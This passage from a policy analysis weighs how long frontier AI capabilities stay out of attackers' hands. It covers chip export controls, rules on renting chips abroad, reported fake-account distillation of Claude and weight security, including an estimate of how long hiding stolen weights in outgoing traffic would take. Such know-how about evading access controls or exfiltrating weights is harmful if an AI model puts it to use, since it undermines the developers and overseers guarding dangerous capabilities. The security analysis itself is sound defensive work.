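The dispute is partly about words. Anthropic wrote in April that the fallout from such capabilities "could be severe", and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos. A clear increase in security incidents could count as severe without being a disaster. But the dispute is also about what attackers would have done with the model in April, before anyone had repaired anything.

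The quiet September is weak evidence on that question. Lambert would expect a quiet month because he thought the danger was modest, and Anthropic would expect one if five months of repairs had worked. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately.

Researchers could help settle the question by giving GLM-5.3 two versions of 100 important programs, one in use on 7 April and one from 28 August, with the same budget for each. If it broke into far more of the April versions, the head start had fixed vulnerabilities that attackers would have used. If it did about equally well on both, the repairs had made little difference. At $1,000 an attempt, one try at each version would cost $200,000. The experiment would also take a good deal of preparation, but the researchers wouldn't need Anthropic's permission.

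Insurers and governments could compare actual break-ins at the first Glasswing partners and at similar organisations that had no access, before and after 28 August. The partners are mostly large and well defended, so the change within each group would be more informative than the number of break-ins. If break-ins rose by 40% among those without access and hardly at all among the partners, this would support Anthropic's case.

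Telling an acceleration from a step change will take a year or more of data on losses. Lambert expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to level off eventually. If losses rise and then fall back as defenders fix the old flaws, Lambert's description will have been about right. If losses stay high because attackers keep exploiting the flaws that new fixes reveal before users install them, the change will look more permanent. In a June analysis, Epoch AI leaned towards the second view, expecting a big increase in successful attacks once such capabilities were widely available unless patching became much faster.

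### Why biology needs longer

Software is well suited to a short window, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of machines in days. For engineered diseases, Toner's examples of preparation include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these examples only as a sketch.

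Within a few months, a government could buy masks or require DNA companies to screen their orders. Vaccines take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and most people waited longer for a dose. A head start as long as Mythos Preview's would have ended less than halfway through those eleven months.

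Those scientists also knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders can search existing software for flaws before anyone attacks it, but they can't list every pathogen that somebody might make. They need defences that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, which could take years of research.

Defenders with a better model than the attacker's might have a proposed vaccine within hours, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Toner thinks that using frontier models to defend against older ones can work to some extent in some cases, but that it should be only one part of the preparation.

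In biology, most of the useful time therefore has to come from early warning. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its own models were "on the cusp" of doing so meaningfully. On that view, governments have already had more than a year to prepare, and waiting for a model that clearly has this ability would waste the most valuable part of the buffer. Toner doesn't promise that starting early will be enough, since several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous.

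## Lengthening the lag, and what that costs

Governments and developers can also try to lengthen the window. A capability spreads by whichever route is quickest, so slowing one route helps only until another becomes quicker. If an open-weight release would have come after six months and distillation after eight, a rule that delays every open-weight release by a year lengthens the window by two months.

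| Measure | Route it slows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Independent training | Smuggling |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Independent training | Data centres the rule doesn't cover |
| Measures against distillation | Distillation | A small share of the outputs may be enough |
| Security for model weights | Theft | Insiders |
| Restraint in publishing methods | Independent training | Rivals find or publish the same methods |
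| Limits on open-weight release | Open-weight release | One developer abroad can still publish |

### Keeping chips out of China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls make a training run more expensive or limit its size. If smuggling doubles what a developer pays for computing power, the extra wait in years is ln(2) divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which training costs fall each year. For the factors used earlier, 4.11 to 13.7, the extra wait is between three and six months. A shortage of chips at any price can cause a longer delay.

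The US has sometimes loosened its rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China would be refused with case-by-case review. In May the bureau reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they are located outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

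Many restricted Nvidia chips reached China anyway. *No Red Flags*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates their total power use at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be enough for about a million chips of the generation used in the Colossus computer, at Colossus's power use per chip. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, which outsiders can't fully check.

Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China lists the country where a product was made, while Taiwan lists the first country it was shipped to. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a plausible price only if many hold AI chips. The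 figures can't show how many of those servers had a licence.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent the chips they couldn't buy, because US law covered the chips' sale but not their remote use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the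 number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

At that size, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take five months. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 15 months at a third of peak speed, so the limit makes it practical to train medium-sized models but hardly frontier ones. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large run between several sites. A company could still rent smaller amounts of compute in unconnected centres to serve customers or run separate experiments.

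The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

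Buyers reacted within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $3 an hour, that money would rent 50 million H100-hours, 18 times the GPU-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Both figures are contract values, and some of the work will move elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and use foreign data centres to run finished models.

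Losing remote access could also slow down Moonshot's releases. Suppose the interval between its major models doubles from six months to a year, each model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out, and nobody else publishes anything better in between. The average lag of the best open-weight model would then grow by about three months, from eight to eleven.

However, Chinese companies may keep some access to the chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

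### How long a lead could controls buy?

In May, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier through talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation. It wrote that the American lead could grow to 12–24 months if the US government and its allies blocked the evasion and distillation. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from such a policy.

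The paper doesn't show where that range comes from, but a rough check is possible. It cites an estimate that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the largest training runs differ by the same factor, the Chinese developer needs between ln(11)/ln(13.7) and ln(11)/ln(4.11) years, or 11 to 20 months, to catch up. The range is therefore credible for models that each side trains by itself. The lead shrinks if Chinese companies spend more each year or concentrate their chips on one large run.

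Some Chinese developers also think computing power is holding them back. TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, saying that the gap may be widening. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the company's chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they gain little by telling customers that their models are falling behind.

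### Does scarcity speed up algorithms?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage forces engineers to find more efficient methods. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which matched models that had used far more computing power, even though its developer trained it on the weaker H800 chips.

A developer with an eleventh of its rival's computing power would need algorithms 11 times as efficient to match it. Its research would have to be more than two years ahead if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, or about one year ahead if they become 10 times as efficient. It would also have to keep its discoveries secret, or the rival could combine them with its greater computing power.

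Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says there is no reason to expect laboratories with little computing power to innovate faster, and that the opposite is more likely. Josephson adds that DeepSeek gained most from methods that work best in large models, so a shortage of computing power makes such methods harder to discover and test. Josephson concludes that export controls slow progress without stopping it.

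Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that people can learn what works at large scale from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. But a Chinese laboratory could rent that many abroad and stay below the November limit. So the new rule restricts large training runs much more than it restricts research, and the argument about scarcity may matter less than either side supposes.

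### How much does distillation help?

Most of the published figures on unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic, which says Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models.

| Anthropic's claim | Companies accused | Exchanges | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
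| September 2026 | Five campaigns, the largest by Alibaba | Nearly 200 million | Not given |

The first row is from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the second is from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) attributes 151 million of the exchanges in the September total to Alibaba. The totals may overlap. China's Commerce Ministry says similar accusations by US officials have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

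Even if all the figures are right, they measure how much the companies copied, not how much their models improved. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for later training, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Beren's view is informed, but Beren is another interested party, working at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils models. If Beren is right, a laboratory without enough chips for reinforcement learning can't get very far by copying. Chip controls would then weaken distillation too, as Anthropic expects.

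Kimi K3's strong results on general benchmarks and weak results on exploits provide some indirect evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that the White House official who accused Moonshot of distillation also accused it of using banned chips, and that the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed. If Moonshot copied Claude, it would have got few examples of advanced cyberattacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes.

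If that explains the gap, filters on a dangerous capability also protect it from being copied. But Moonshot may have put less work into cybersecurity. Any protection for the public lasted only about a month, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at exploits.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. A laboratory could measure this by training two copies of a base model with the same computing budget, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and then finding the closed model that each copy matches. The gap between those closed models' release dates would be the number of months saved. Until someone does this, Anthropic's claim that distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' position is plausible but unmeasured.

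### Stopping the copying

Alibaba's alleged 29 million exchanges come to 1,160 per account, or about 13 a day over three months. A busy programmer could send that many, so a developer has to look for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or similar questions. It helps if companies share what they find. Anthropic wants the US government to make such sharing easier and to state in law that these campaigns are illegal.

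Since 1,000 examples can be enough to adapt a strong model, cutting the number of exchanges may not help much. A company that blocked 99% of 29 million exchanges would still let 290,000 through. A Chinese laboratory could also pay experts in China to write examples. Beren thinks this would work about as well but be slower and more expensive. Measures against distillation are thus more likely to raise the cost of following the frontier than to prevent it.

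They also affect companies that no one accuses of wrongdoing. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. The American developers of GPT and Claude forbid this use of their models. Sequoia invests in AI companies and would benefit from looser terms, but the example shows that developers can turn to foreign models when American ones are off limits.

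### Protecting weights and methods

Stolen weights would give the thief the whole model at once. One defence is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows copying because the weights are so large. Suppose a closed model's weights take up 2,000 GB, and its data centre sends out 100 million answers a day of 4 KB each, or 400 GB. If the operator limits traffic to little more than that, a thief who hides the weights in 1% of it needs 500 days to copy them. The limit doesn't stop an employee from copying them to a storage device in an afternoon, so the operator also has to restrict who can reach the machines and require a second person to approve any copy.

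Export law adds little here. The January 2025 rule described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) introduced controls on closed models' weights. The government stopped enforcing that rule within months, and the November 2026 rule removed the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. A licence requirement could have stopped a company from sending weights to a foreign partner, but it would not have stopped theft.

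Methods are harder to keep secret than weights, because people can explain them in conversation or take them to a new job. Epoch AI considers such leaks a likely way for poorer laboratories to stay competitive, since they spare them the cost of the research. If secrecy cut the algorithmic gain available to followers from a factor of 10 a year to a factor of 3, a rival with $200 million would need 14 months instead of seven to match a $1 billion run. A firm with $1 million would need 4.9 years instead of 2.6.

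That is close to the most that secrecy could achieve, because other laboratories make their own discoveries and some publish them. A developer could keep most research open by withholding only the methods that give the largest gains. Outsiders would then have trouble knowing how fast algorithms are improving, so their forecasts of the lag would get worse.

### One publisher is enough

Open-weight release has been the quickest route to the public in the recent cases, so limits on it could lengthen the window most. They are also the easiest to undo, because it takes only one developer releasing its weights. If five developers have a capability and each has a 90% chance of holding back its weights for a year, the chance that all five do is 59%, assuming they decide independently. With ten developers, it is 35%.

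After a developer publishes a model's weights, chip controls and account checks no longer keep its capabilities from anyone with enough hardware to run it. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Other developers can also use the published model as a teacher to train their own models, as Thinking Machines did.

A US ban on open-weight releases would bind American companies but leave the leading Chinese models online. A shared limit would have to include China, whose companies have conflicting incentives. In May, Anthropic observed that they seemed to be keeping their best models closed, yet Z.ai and Moonshot later published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A short, agreed delay for models that pass a specified danger test would restrict each company less than a ban, and Z.ai's two-week pause shows that at least one Chinese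 company will accept some delay.

### Who pays for a longer lag

A longer lag keeps powerful models in fewer hands for longer. Five American companies already held most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic argues that a wide American lead would let democracies set the rules and would relieve the pressure to release models before testing them properly. It also expects frontier models to help build their successors, so that an advantage in computing power keeps growing.

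That second argument should worry anyone who isn't sure the leader will behave well. If having a lead helps extend it, a measure meant to gain two years could make the advantage permanent. The people who hold it would face less competition, and fewer outsiders could check their claims. Foreign allies would also depend on them. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department cut off British as well as Chinese users.

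Universities would lose in other ways. They can't afford to train frontier models, and researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, which an API doesn't provide. Chip controls aimed at China barely affect American university labs, but secrecy about methods and limits on open weights would directly restrict their research. Some of the lost work would be safety research that could have made a later release less dangerous.

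Lengthening the lag also delays defenders who could use the model to prevent damage. In the earlier example, publishing the weights cost the public a net $6 million a month, so six more months of restriction would save $36 million. But if defenders with the model could prevent $12 million of damage a month instead of $4 million, those six months would cost the public $12 million. Before lengthening a window, a government should find out whether publishing the weights would cause more damage than it prevents, and which defenders are still waiting for access.

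### Public computing programmes

Governments also shorten the lag on purpose. Programmes such as the US NAIRR and national machines such as Germany's JUPITER give researchers computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. Each tenfold increase in what a project can spend brings a given model within reach 11 to 20 months sooner, at the same rates of progress as before.

A project with 1% of JUPITER gets about 2 million chip-hours a year, three-quarters of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run took. With the whole machine, it could finish that run in five days. The operator has to choose between many small allocations, which suit most university research, and a few very large ones, which academics need to test methods that work only at scale.

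A one-off grant of computing power soon loses value. Frontier hardware spending has doubled every year. At that rate, a programme with a fixed budget equal to 8% of the leading developer's spending would fall to 1% in three years.

Unlike an open-weight release, a public programme can shorten the lag for universities without shortening it for criminals, because the operator knows the applicants and can see which jobs they run. This advantage disappears if a project releases the weights of a dangerous model. A sensible policy would let researchers publish most results freely but require a capability test before they release the weights of the largest models.

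### Wider use under supervision

Supervised access lets people use a model or chip while someone else keeps control of it. The January chip rule requires a form of this for sales of H200-class chips to China. According to BIS, the exporter must show that the buyer will screen remote users, and must list any with links to certain countries, including China and Russia. An independent laboratory must also check the chips before they leave the United States.

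Renting out chips offers more control than selling them, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, while a government can't easily recover a chip it has allowed abroad. This is a reason to license some remote use instead of refusing all of it. The supervisor would need to know who is behind an account, which the distillation campaigns are said to have concealed.

For models, developers could admit many more hospitals, universities and small software teams to the kind of tiered programme that Anthropic opened in October. Suppose one approved organisation in a thousand misuses its access each year. A developer should then expect one case every five years with 200 organisations, and twenty cases a year with 20,000. It could investigate each case and close the account, which it could not do if the organisation had downloaded the model. Researchers who need to examine the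 weights could do so on the developer's machines and take away their results but not the weights.

Supervision requires users to trust the developer with confidential code or patient data, and a company that decides who may use its model could favour its customers or turn away its critics. Published criteria, an outside body to hear appeals and a guaranteed notice period before any cut-off would reduce that power. They would also give a foreign hospital more reason to rely on supervised access rather than download an open-weight model.
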